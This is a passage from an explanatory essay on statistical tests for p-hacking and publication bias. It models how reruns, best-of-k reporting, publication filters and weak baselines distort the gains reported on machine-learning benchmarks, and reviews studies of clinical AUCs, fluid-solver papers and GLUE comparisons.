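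As Cerqueti and Ventura (2026) outline in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, the test sorts the marks into narrow bins, estimates a smooth curve separately on each side of the cutoff, and follows both curves to the cutoff. The curve from below reaches height f⁻ there, and the curve from above reaches f⁺. The test then checks whether the gap between the two heights is larger than chance would explain.

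Suppose the three bins below the cutoff hold 30, 40 and 50 results and the three above it hold 60, 70 and 80. A caliper test covering all six bins would compare 120 with 210 and find a large excess above the cutoff. But a straight line through the lower three bins reaches 55 at the cutoff, and so does a line through the upper three, so a density test would find no jump.

The test requires some judgement, because the user must choose the type of curve and how much data around the cutoff to include. It also assumes that scores can take any value, but exam marks are often whole numbers, and accuracy on the bird benchmark moves in steps of 0.02 percentage points, or one photograph in 5,000. Frandsen's 2017 version for such scores follows McCrary's idea and counts observations on each side of the cutoff. Cerqueti and Ventura object that these counts can differ even when scores behave the same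 way on both sides, and they propose comparing the shapes of the two sides instead.

Another test, from Bugni and Canay, takes a fixed number of observations nearest the cutoff and treats the side each one falls on as a coin toss. If 15 of the nearest 20 fall on one side, the p-value is 0.041. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) extends this test to boundaries such as those on a map, and warns that failing to find a jump does not prove that the study design is valid.

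### A literature with almost nothing near the threshold

All of these tests need enough results close to the threshold. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) had too few in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, which re-examined 291 estimates, from 42 studies, of how much schoolchildren fell behind during the pandemic. Learning losses are negative here, so the threshold is a test statistic of −1.96. Only three estimates fell within 0.10 of it, two of them on the non-significant side. Within 0.40 there were 16, with a weak excess of significant results, but within 0.50 the excess was no longer significant.

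The p-curve failed because the studies were too large. The median sample was 50,000 students and the largest was nearly 11 million, so even moderate effects had very large z-scores. The software recorded 61 of the p-values as zero, and about 175 more were below 0.001. Almost every estimate fell in the first bin whether or not anyone had selected it.

Earlier reviews looked for a spike at the threshold, among other signs, and generally concluded that publication bias was not a major concern. Only three estimates fell in the window, so the lack of a spike was very weak evidence against publication bias. Luskova and colleagues found some signs of selective reporting with other methods, but their preferred corrections only reduced the estimated loss from about 35% of a school year to 30%.

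### Selection that leaves no trace

More data would not always help. Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, proves that some kinds of selection are invisible in the distribution of published results, however many results there are. The argument starts from a simple model of an honest z-score:

T = H + Z

H is the true effect divided by its standard error, and Z is random noise that follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. H varies across studies, but the noise spreads each value into a smooth bell curve. A histogram of results reported without selection must therefore be smooth, whatever the mixture of true effects. Faridani calls selection detectable if no mixture of true effects could have produced the published curve without it.

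Suppose a researcher reports the first attempt if it is significant, and otherwise makes a second attempt and reports the higher of the two. The distribution of reported results will always jump at the threshold, because the researcher treats results differently on either side of it. No mixture of true effects can explain the jump, because any such mixture would produce a smooth curve without selective reporting.

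But the jump may be tiny. If the effect doesn't exist and the two attempts are independent, the density is proportional to 1 + F just above 1.96 and to 2F just below it, where F = 0.975 is the chance that one attempt falls below the threshold. The ratio is 1.975/1.95, a jump of 1.3%. Even if the curve were otherwise level, a caliper test would need roughly 150,000 results in its window to detect this reliably. If the researcher instead reported the second attempt whenever the first failed, the density just below the threshold would be proportional to F alone, and the density would double at the threshold. How easy p-hacking is to detect therefore depends heavily on which result researchers report when both attempts fail.

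Now suppose the researcher always makes two attempts and reports the higher, whether or not the first was significant. If true effects follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, the published score is

T = Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃)

where Z₁ is the true effect and the maximum is the noise after selection. But an honest researcher would produce exactly the same distribution if Z₁ were the noise and max(Z₂, Z₃) were the true effect. Nobody could tell from the published results whether the effects were typically larger or the researchers had picked the higher score.

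The same holds for the best of k attempts if the true effects vary enough. Faridani's condition is that they include an independent bell-shaped component with variance s² such that

s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same effect. For the best of five independent attempts, s² must be at least 0.8. If the true effects are all zero, this kind of selection can be detected, because it makes the published scores less spread out than honest noise would. With eight attempts the variance is 0.37, whereas honest results must have a variance of at least 1.

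Researchers can also report the estimate honestly but understate its noise. If they halve the standard error, studies of nonexistent effects will come out significant about 33% of the time instead of 5%. The distribution of z-scores will look like that of a field with honest reporting and many large effects.

A publication filter can be equally hard to detect. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) simulates a sharp filter, which publishes every significant result but only one in ten of the others, and a smooth one, in which the chance of publication falls gradually as the p-value rises. The sharp filter creates a tenfold drop at 0.05, while the smooth one leaves no jump because it publishes 66% of results with a p-value of 0.049 and 65% of those at 0.051. Faridani gives an extreme example of a smooth filter, an editor who publishes each result with a probability equal to the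 chance that its true effect is positive. If true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the published results look exactly like those of a field where every effect is positive, although a third of them come from negative effects.

Even detectable selection is hard to find when it is rare. When true effects vary over a continuous range, no valid test has useful power if the share of researchers who select results is around 1/√n, where n is the number of results. That share is roughly 1% for 10,000 results and 10% for 100. Finding no distortion is therefore weak evidence of honest reporting, while finding one is much stronger evidence that something has affected the results.

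Faridani also developed a test that measures how far a set of published results lies from the nearest distribution that honest reporting could produce. When applied to 19,155 of the economics results that Brodeur and colleagues collected, the test detected distortions for all four methods, including randomised trials, which had shown no excess at the threshold. Rounding could not explain these distortions. Neither this test nor the older ones detected a significant distortion in 17,680 results from 5,310 large medical trials.

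The size of a jump is also a poor measure of how much damage selection does. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 is only 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to replicate than one with a p-value of 0.10. Pushing results from 0.06 to 0.049 visibly changes a histogram, even though a finding at 0.06 is only slightly more doubtful than one at 0.049. Selection that doesn't produce a jump can exaggerate effects far more.

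### Computing papers and machine-learning tables

Human–computer interaction is one of the parts of computing where these tests fit best, because its researchers often run experiments on people and report p-values. *The Continued Prevalence of Dichotomous Inferences at CHI* (Besançon and Dragicevic, 2019) analysed nine years of papers from CHI, a leading conference in the field. The analysis suggested that methodologists' calls to stop sorting results into significant and non-significant had had no influence there. The incentive to get p-values below 0.05 therefore remained, but this doesn't show whether they cluster just below it.

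In computing as a whole, only a minority of papers use a significance threshold, and nearly all of those report at least one significant result. This is weak evidence of selective reporting, because a paper that tests many hypotheses will often have at least one significant result even if it reports every test.

Machine-learning tables usually lack the numbers these tests need. Brodeur and colleagues could calculate z-scores because 91% of the results they collected came with a standard error. The bird table gives no σ, and the z-score of 0.85 assumes σ is 0.25 points. If σ is 0.1 points, the z-score is 2.1, just above the threshold. Without σ, nobody can place the paper on a p-curve or in a caliper window.

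A density test on the gains themselves would avoid this problem, since zero is the same threshold in every paper, but rounding can create false jumps. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) explains that rounding alone can make a p-curve discontinuous, and that adding small random numbers to undo the rounding can change the conclusions substantially. Machine-learning papers often give scores to one decimal place, so only five gains are possible from −0.2 to +0.2. If 20 papers report each of these gains, counting ties as wins gives 60 wins and 40 losses, the same split that looked significant in the caliper example. Excluding the ties leaves 40 wins and 40 losses.

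Papers also report many comparisons that depend on one another. A table with eight baselines and twelve datasets contains 96 gains, and each score for the new method enters eight of them, so a lucky score raises all eight. In the caliper example, if each paper had contributed ten gains that always moved together, 60 wins out of 100 would be no stronger evidence than 6 out of 10. Using one result per paper removes this dependence but discards most of the data. When *Detecting p-hacking* did this with p-values from biomedical papers, it found that detection may require quite large samples.

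Even if every table included p-values, researchers could still choose which datasets to report. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* shows that when a method is no better than the baseline, a researcher who tests it on N datasets has a 1 − 0.95ᴺ probability of finding at least one gain significant at the 5% level. This probability is 64% for 20 datasets. Reporting half of the datasets doesn't solve the problem, because the ten best results out of 20 would still have a combined z-score of about 2.4 on average.

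## What selective reporting would do to the distribution of gains

A simple model can show how each kind of selection would change published gains. Suppose a team knows its baseline's exact score and tests a new method whose true gain over the baseline is zero. Any gain the team measures is then run-to-run noise, which the model treats as a bell curve centred on zero with spread σ. In the formulas below, φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value drawn from it falls below x. φ(0) is 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5.

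### Three routes to a positive gain

Suppose first that every team runs its method once and writes a paper only if the gain is positive. Nobody chooses among runs, so the only selection is the publication filter. Half of the projects disappear, and the density of the published gains is twice that of the original curve:

f(x) = (2/σ) φ(x/σ), for x > 0

This is called a half-normal curve. It is highest at zero, where the density is 0.80/σ, and its median is 0.67σ. If σ is 0.25 points, as in the bird example, half of the published gains are below 0.17 points.

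Now suppose that teams repeat the experiment until a run beats the baseline. The reported run is a draw from the same bell curve that happened to be positive, so the published gains follow the same half-normal curve. Every project now ends in a paper, after two runs on average, whereas only half do when teams run once and publish only positive gains. A reader who sees only the published gains can't tell which practice produced them.

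Best-of-five reporting gives a different curve. All five runs fall below zero in one project out of 32, so 31 out of 32 projects "win". For the best run to land at x, one of the five must land there and the other four must fall below it:

f(x) = (5/σ) φ(x/σ) Φ(x/σ)⁴

The median gain is 1.13σ, or 1.15σ if the losing projects are left out. Gains close to zero are rare because the other four runs must all be negative, which has a probability of 1/16. Among the winning projects, the density just above zero is 0.13/σ, about a sixth of what a single run with a filter produces.

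| Published gain | One run with a filter, or repeating until ahead | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5σ | 38% | 13% |
| 0.5σ to σ | 30% | 27% |
| σ to 1.5σ | 18% | 30% |
| 1.5σ to 2σ | 9% | 19% |
| Above 2σ | 5% | 11% |
| Papers per 100 projects | 50 or 100 | 97 |

The publication filter alone can produce a pile-up just above zero, even in a field where every team does one run and reports it accurately. Reporting only the best of many runs nearly empties that region. With ten runs instead of five, the density just above zero falls to about 1% of the single-run figure, so a shortage of tiny gains is not a sign of good practice.

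The size of a single gain is also weak evidence of whether a paper reported selectively. The bird paper's gain of 0.3 points is 1.2σ. In the single-run field, 23% of published gains would be at least that large, compared with 47% in the best-of-five field.

### Companies have to report their losses

In accounting, a jump at zero is informative partly because listed companies must report their results whether good or bad. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticises a proposal by the US securities regulator to let companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. Even under that proposal, companies could report less often but couldn't skip a report because they had lost money.

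If machine-learning teams had the same duty to publish, the reported gains in an honest field would form the whole bell curve, with a density of 0.40/σ just on either side of zero and no jump. If teams instead repeated their experiments until they beat the baseline, the density would be 0.80/σ just above zero, and there would be no results below it. Because publication is voluntary, both fields produce this second distribution, so its shape cannot distinguish them.

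The same difficulty arises with p-values. A publication filter can produce a jump at a significance threshold, and so can researchers who stop once they reach it. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* notes that nobody can in general separate the two causes without further assumptions. The problem is worse in machine learning because the filter may remove nearly all gains below zero.

According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids, and 93% claimed to beat the traditional numerical methods. They concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning performs worse.

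They also found that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines, which would change the histogram too. If the baseline scores 2σ lower than it would in a fair comparison, the reported gains of an equally good method centre on 2σ. A single run then beats the baseline 98% of the time, and the density just above zero is only 0.06/σ. A weak baseline therefore leaves even fewer gains just above zero than best-of-five reporting does.

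### Small adjustments and fresh starts

Researchers also have less control over their results than executives have over reported earnings. An executive who is one cent short of a profit can look for one more cent and stop there, but a researcher who retrains a model with a new seed can't control how high the next score will be.

Simonsohn, one of the psychologists who introduced the p-curve, calls these slow and fast p-hacking. In his simulation on the research-methods blog Data Colada, both raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking made p-values bunch just below 0.05.

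Some choices in machine learning shift a result only slightly. A team can change the rule that extracts answers from a model's output, drop a few ambiguous test items, or pick a slightly earlier saved copy of the model. Suppose a team can add up to 0.5σ to its gain this way, and does so only when that lifts the gain just above zero. About 19% of projects would have landed between −0.5σ and zero, and all of them now appear just above zero. Of every 100 projects, 69 now produce papers, and 55% of the published gains are below 0.5σ, compared with 38% without the adjustments. This kind of selection would produce the excess that accounting researchers look for.

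It also lowers the average published gain, from 0.80σ to 0.58σ, because projects that the filter would have removed now enter the literature with gains close to zero. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, researchers can spend resources to redraw an estimate or to shift it by a chosen amount. Redrawing always adds to the bias that selective publication causes, whereas shifting adds to it when the filter is weak and reduces it when the filter is strong.

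Cai and colleagues also fitted the model to two collections of studies. They estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias by as much as 54% in research on behavioural nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) and increased it by 27% in research on development aid and growth. They call this evidence suggestive, and it depends on assuming that true effects follow a bell curve. A lower average bias also doesn't make the extra papers worth having, because in the example above, none of the 19 added per 100 projects describes a better method.

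### When true gains vary

Some new methods are truly better than the baseline and others are worse. If their true gains also follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread σ as the noise, the observed gains have a spread of √2 × σ, so their curve is lower and wider. For a single run with a filter, the density just above zero falls from 0.80/σ to 0.56/σ.

Rerunning each method until it beats the baseline now gives a different curve. For a method with true gain g, the density of reported gains just above zero is φ(g/σ) / [σ Φ(g/σ)], which averages 0.90/σ over all methods. The increase comes from bad methods. A method that is truly worse than the baseline by 2σ has a 2.3% chance of winning on each run, so with one run per project it is almost never reported. A team that keeps rerunning it will need 44 runs on average to get a win, and the margin will typically be small.

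Teams don't rerun experiments indefinitely. If every team gives up after four failed runs, 80% of projects yield a paper, and the density of reported gains just above zero is 0.71/σ.

| When true gains have spread σ | One run with a filter | Repeating until ahead | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that yield a winning paper | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Density just above zero | 0.56/σ | 0.90/σ | 0.25/σ |
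| Published gains below 0.5σ | 28% | 38% | 15% |
| Average published gain | 1.13σ | 0.90σ | 1.52σ |
| Average true gain of published methods | 0.56σ | 0 | 0.25σ |

The last two rows show that a small average gain doesn't mean results were reported honestly. When researchers repeat runs until their method beats the baseline, the published gains are the smallest, but on average none of that gain is real, because good and bad methods all get published. When they run each method once and filter the results, half of the average gain is real.

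Inferring the reporting habit from the density just above zero requires knowing the spread of true gains. A density of 0.71/σ could mean that teams try up to four times and true gains have a spread of σ, or equally that every team runs its method once and true gains have a spread of 0.52σ. The average true gain matters too, since single runs of methods that are all 0.16σ worse than the baseline would give 0.90/σ. σ must also be measured to convert a density from percentage points into units of σ.

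The rest of the curve may not show whether reporting was selective. If true gains have spread σ, they vary enough to meet Faridani's condition for hiding the selection of the best of five independent attempts, so a field with larger true gains and no selective reporting could produce exactly the same results.

A noisy baseline has the same effect as varying true gains. If each team measures its baseline in one run with noise σ and compares every attempt with that score, a baseline score that is low by chance raises every measured gain, just as a better method would. The first four rows of the table then apply even if every new method is exactly as good as the baseline, but the average true gain is zero in every column.

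### The best score so far is too high

The expected value of the highest of k scores grows with k, but by less with each added run. These figures assume independent runs with normally distributed noise.

| Attempts | Expected best score above the true value | In points, if σ is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.81 |

The upward bias occurs with any distribution of noise, not just the bell curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof. If one score falls below x with probability F(x), then all N scores fall below x with probability F(x) raised to the power N, which is smaller wherever F is between 0 and 1. The best score is therefore higher on average than a typical one whenever there is any noise.

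Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, list the largest possible bias for several kinds of noise. For five independent attempts with identically distributed noise, the bias can't exceed 1.33σ whatever the shape of the noise, so the bell-curve figure of 1.16σ is not much below the maximum.

A whole field can produce this bias even if each team makes only one attempt. The state of the art is the highest of many reported scores, and some of them were lucky. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, work through a case with 1,000 independent classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and a test set of 3,000 items. The noise here comes from which items happen to be in the test set. If P is the chance that one classifier makes at most z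 errors, the chance that at least one of m classifiers does so is

1 − (1 − P)ᵐ

From this they calculate an expected best score of 91.73%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05% would, by the usual standards, be a significant improvement on 90%. But it would have only a 10% chance of beating the expected best score, so it would usually look like a failure.

The bias is smaller in more realistic cases. If the true accuracies are spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, the weaker classifiers have little chance of coming first, and the expected best score falls to 91.30%. If all the classifiers are equally good but tend to get the same items right, the expected best score is 91.40%. With both changes, it is 91.01%, which is still a full point too high.

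Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much sharing test questions reduces the inflation of the winning score. They compared eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, using 64 questions in total. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the highest score was 18.9 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When all eight answered the same 64, the excess was 3.1 points. In the shared test, each score was based on more questions, and an easy set of questions raised every configuration's score instead of just one.

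Møllersen and Holsbø also tried to correct real winning scores from Kaggle competitions. In one, 3,498 teams predicted people's risk of obesity, and the winner scored 91.16%. The corrected estimate of the state of the art was 90.62%, and 1,134 teams had scored above that. In another, on diseases of cassava leaves, the winner's 91.32% was far ahead of nearly everyone else's score, and the correction left it unchanged. The exact figures are uncertain because the corrections depend on how strongly the classifiers' errors are assumed to be correlated.

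An inflated record also affects the gains of later papers. Suppose the record is the best of 100 runs by equally good methods, so it is about 2.51σ too high. An equally good new method has a 0.6% chance of beating it in one run, and when it does, the median margin is only 0.24σ. With σ at 0.25 points, that is three photographs in the bird benchmark. The density of these margins just above zero is 2.8/σ, about three and a half times the density for a single run against an accurately measured baseline. The margins cluster closer to zero than in any of the earlier cases with independent runs, even though nobody in this example has rerun or adjusted anything.

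Something similar may be happening on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked the entries again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After rescaling for the number of tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score was 0.9 points too high.

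During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points, small enough that luck in the choice of tasks could have produced them. The comparison is rough because the 0.9-point estimate applies to the 2026 leaders, not to each earlier record, and the seven improvements may still be real.

Xu and colleagues found the problem on other benchmarks too. Across 14 of them, the correction for the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. To check the method, they split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and 0.73 after. Larger test sets reduce the bias, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

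### Innocent reasons for small gains

Some small gains have causes other than noise or selection. Large gains are impossible on a saturated benchmark, where the best methods already get nearly everything right. Much research is also incremental, and a team that changes one part of the best existing method can usually expect a small, positive true gain.

Both put many honest results just above zero. A caliper test would flag them, but the difference between the counts just above and just below zero may reflect only the shape of the underlying distribution, as *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) also warns.

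Rounding can change the size of a reported gain. If a baseline scores 91.84% and a new method 91.86%, a table with one decimal place will show 91.8 and 91.9, a gain five times too large. If the scores are 91.76% and 91.84%, the table will show a tie, even though the true difference is four times as big as in the first example. The smallest possible gain also depends on the size of the test set. With one scored run, it is 0.02 points on 5,000 photographs, 0.2 on 500 tasks and 2 on 50 tasks. A histogram that pools these benchmarks will therefore have unintended gaps and clumps.

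### A test that could work

A convincing test needs data that include losses, a measured σ, and two groups of results that differ only in how much the authors wanted to beat the baseline.

The secondary cells of results tables are the easiest source for estimating the spread of true gains. A paper usually has one headline comparison, such as the average score or the best-known dataset, and many other cells in which the new method sometimes loses. Authors have less reason to rerun an experiment to improve a minor cell, so the gains in these cells are less affected by selection. Suppose these gains have a spread of 0.35 points, and reruns show a σ of 0.25 against a carefully measured baseline. The true gains then have a spread of √(0.35² − 0.25²), or about 0.25, as in the earlier table. In that case, 28% of headline gains should be below 0.5σ if authors run each experiment once and filter the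 results, and 38% if they repeat it until the new method is ahead.

If every team behaved the same way, about 150 papers, each contributing one headline gain, would usually be enough to tell these apart. If only one project in five kept repeating its experiment until it beat the baseline, the figure would rise by about 3.5 percentage points and the test would need about 1,300 papers. The test would also work only if headline and secondary results had similar true gains. That is doubtful, because authors may pick the headline dataset because their method does well on it. They can also leave out secondary datasets with embarrassing results.

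Any such test should include comparisons in which the true gain is known to be zero. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) built a set of these to study benchmarks on which one language model grades another's answers. For twelve of the systems, Anand collected two further sets of answers under identical settings, so any difference between a system's sets had to be noise. Putting repeated sets like these through the same rounding and table-reading steps as the published results would measure σ and reveal any false jump created by the analysis.

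Shared tasks, in which organisers score every team's entry on the same test data, remove most of the publication filter because losing entries stay on the list. Some of these tasks let teams see their test scores and resubmit, and others don't. If the organisers publish a baseline and teams resubmit until they beat it, the number of entries should jump at the baseline's score only in the first kind of task. A smooth spread of true gains can't produce that difference. But teams mostly want to beat each other, and may not care about the organisers' baseline. If they instead make a fixed number of attempts and keep the best, neither kind of task would show a jump.

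Registered studies could separate the filter from selective reporting most directly. Teams would submit a proposal that fixes the method, baseline, datasets and number of seeds before any run. The organisers would then randomly assign the accepted proposals to two groups. Teams in one group would have to follow their plans and publish the results whatever they were, while teams in the other would proceed as usual but log every run. Random assignment would prevent researchers from saving the registered format for their riskier ideas.

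The first group's results would show the spread and average of true gains plus noise. In the second group, the organisers could count how many projects ended in a winning paper, which can't be worked out from published papers alone. If true gains have spread σ, the share of projects ending in a winning paper would be 50% for single runs with a filter, 83% for best of five and 100% for repeating until ahead. About 20 projects would usually be enough to distinguish 50% from 83%. The main weakness is that researchers may behave better than usual if they know someone will read their logs.

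Retesting published methods would measure the damage, whatever caused it. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* proposes an "inspector" who runs the method on a fresh random sample of datasets and compares the average gain with the published one. If the published average covers n datasets and the inspector's covers m, and gains vary across datasets with a spread of 1, the test statistic is

z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/n + 1/m)

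Suppose researchers test a worthless method on 20 datasets and report only the ten best results. The published gain will average about 0.77 standard deviations, while a retest on fresh datasets will average about zero. With ten fresh datasets, the z-score for the difference is typically 1.7, short of the usual 1.96, and with 40 it is 2.2. A retest therefore needs considerably more datasets than the paper reported, and even then it will miss many cases. A lower average in the retest also doesn't show whether the researchers reported only their best datasets or the paper was published because its results happened to be good.

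## Gains collected from published papers

Nobody seems to have tested machine-learning papers for a jump at zero in the density of reported gains. Searches of arXiv, where most of the field's papers appear, and of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no such study. The nearest evidence comes from scores or gains that several groups collected from published papers for other purposes.

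### Scores that just pass a round number

*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to a direct test. It examined models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. Researchers often rate these models by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. By a common convention, an AUC of 0.7 is acceptable, 0.8 is excellent and 0.9 is outstanding, but these thresholds have no scientific basis.

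White and colleagues extracted 306,888 AUC values from PubMed abstracts, sorted them into bins 0.01 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the histogram. Values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 were more common than the curve predicted, and values just below were rarer. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest value from each abstract. They excluded values with a single decimal place, because rounding alone would have created spikes at the thresholds.

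This sample has an advantage over a collection of gains because it includes results on both sides of the threshold, since journals do publish models with an AUC of 0.78. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which accepts negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty, so it seems to come from authors more than from editors. It is less clear what the authors did. White and colleagues list many possibilities, such as picking the best random seed, dropping patients who are hard to fit, and rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Authors may also have left the weaker models out of their abstracts. These explanations can't be told apart using the smooth curve, because it is fitted to all the bins, and shortfalls in some bins must then be balanced by surpluses in others, whether results moved across the threshold or disappeared.

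The study is good evidence that people who build predictive models respond to thresholds, even arbitrary ones. It doesn't show that they respond the same way to a baseline, because an AUC of 0.8 is a score rather than a gain. The sample also includes conventional statistical models, not just machine learning.

### Few papers report a loss

If researchers published every comparison, many papers would report losses to the baseline. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) counted such losses in the review of fluid equations mentioned earlier. They looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that the machine-learning solver was faster, 4 that it was slower, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

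Wins therefore outnumber losses 19 to one, but that ratio doesn't show how many losses went unpublished. Researchers choose problems where they expect to do well, and a new solver may beat a decades-old method more easily than a new image classifier beats last year's.

To look for selective reporting within papers, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks. This popular technique is much slower than standard solvers on problems of this kind, and they argue that the researchers knew it. Only 5 of the 60 articles compared its speed with that of standard solvers in the abstract, and only 7 did so anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers, 61 reported speed in the abstract.

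The contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because an article had to compare speeds to be among the 76. The low figure for the slower technique is informative even without the contrast. The technique's users may care more about its other advantages and see no need to repeat a known weakness, but a reader of these articles would seldom learn that the older method is faster.

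Losses are rare in the wider field too. *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022) used a language model to rate the stance of AI papers and found that fewer than 4% were negative. Stance is only a rough guide to losses, since a paper can sound positive while its method loses on several datasets. McGreivy and Hakim examined a random sample of papers that apply machine learning to equations like those above. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

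### Baselines weaker than the best available

Researchers can also avoid a loss by comparing their method with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 winning articles by two rules: a fair comparison must hold either accuracy or running time equal, and it must use an efficient numerical method. Many articles broke the first rule by timing the highly accurate solver that had produced their training data. A numerical solver can run much faster on a coarser grid, so timing it at full accuracy against a less accurate network exaggerates the network's advantage.

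By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one, and the other 2 could not be classified with certainty. If we count only wins against strong baselines, and assume that the four losing articles also used strong ones, the ratio of wins to losses falls from 19:1 to 3.5:1. The fair comparisons also tended to show smaller gains. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten results with stronger baselines, the baseline won in seven.

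Two people made these judgements, and both had set out to criticise the field. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure about the first rule, and published their reasons for each rating.

The most recent collection relies less on individual judgement and covers graph learning, which deals with data made up of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method's score was significantly below a score that another paper had already published for the same method.

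That percentage is higher than the rate for individual results, only 16.8% of which had a significantly better earlier value. If each result independently had a 16.8% chance of having one, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one such result. Most of these papers therefore probably have a few outdated numbers rather than a whole table of weak baselines.

Ritzert's test also tends to find too many gaps. It counts any difference as significant when neither paper gives a standard deviation, and it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. It uses the best earlier score, which will often be a lucky one for the same reason that the state of the art is too high. Some scores may also come from slightly different experiments that use the same method name.

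But luck is unlikely to explain all the gaps. In 38.5% of the outdated cases, the better published value would have moved the method at least halfway to the best score on the dataset. A simple network now holds the best score on Peptides-struct, a benchmark of molecules, although the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a much lower score for that network. The rates were lower on a group of datasets whose organisers keep a public leaderboard. This suggests that some authors use weak baselines because they don't know about better results, though these datasets may also have clearer rules.

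In the earlier model, weak baselines also make narrow wins look larger, so a direct test for clustering just above zero can miss it.

### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Whether a gain is larger than the noise depends on the minimum detectable difference. If an evaluation runs each of two methods m times, with the same run-to-run noise σ, the limit is

L = c × σ × √(2/m)

The two common choices of c are 1.96 and 2.80. With c = 1.96, L is the smallest measured gain that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. A method whose true gain is exactly L would reach significance only half the time, because noise would push the other half of its measurements below L. With c = 2.80, a method whose true gain is L would reach significance 80% of the time.

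For the bird classifier, with a σ of 0.25 points and one run of each method, the first limit is 0.69 points and the second is 0.99. With five runs of each method, the limits fall to 0.31 and 0.44. The reported gain of 0.3 points is below all four limits. The limits account only for noise between runs, and the choice of test photographs adds more noise.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, made an early comparison of this kind for GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tasks. They used the stricter limit, with 80% power, and a test that counts only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the bird example, the 15-photograph gain would be significant under this test only if there were fewer than 59 such photographs. It would be remarkable for two classifiers that each make about 400 errors to differ on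 so few.

Card and colleagues labelled 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers. Here are the results for six of the tasks.

| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
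| QNLI (questions) | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The average gain was below the limit on the three smallest test sets and above it on the others. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of past comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been statistically significant. They had to predict how often the models agreed, because most papers didn't report a significance test or publish the answers needed to run one. These mixed results date from a period when new language models were producing unusually large gains.

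Translation research had similar problems. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. A growing number relied only on differences in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, without a significance test or human evaluation. Recent papers also tended to copy scores from earlier work without checking that the data were the same. Card and colleagues estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point, so smaller gains would often be inconclusive.

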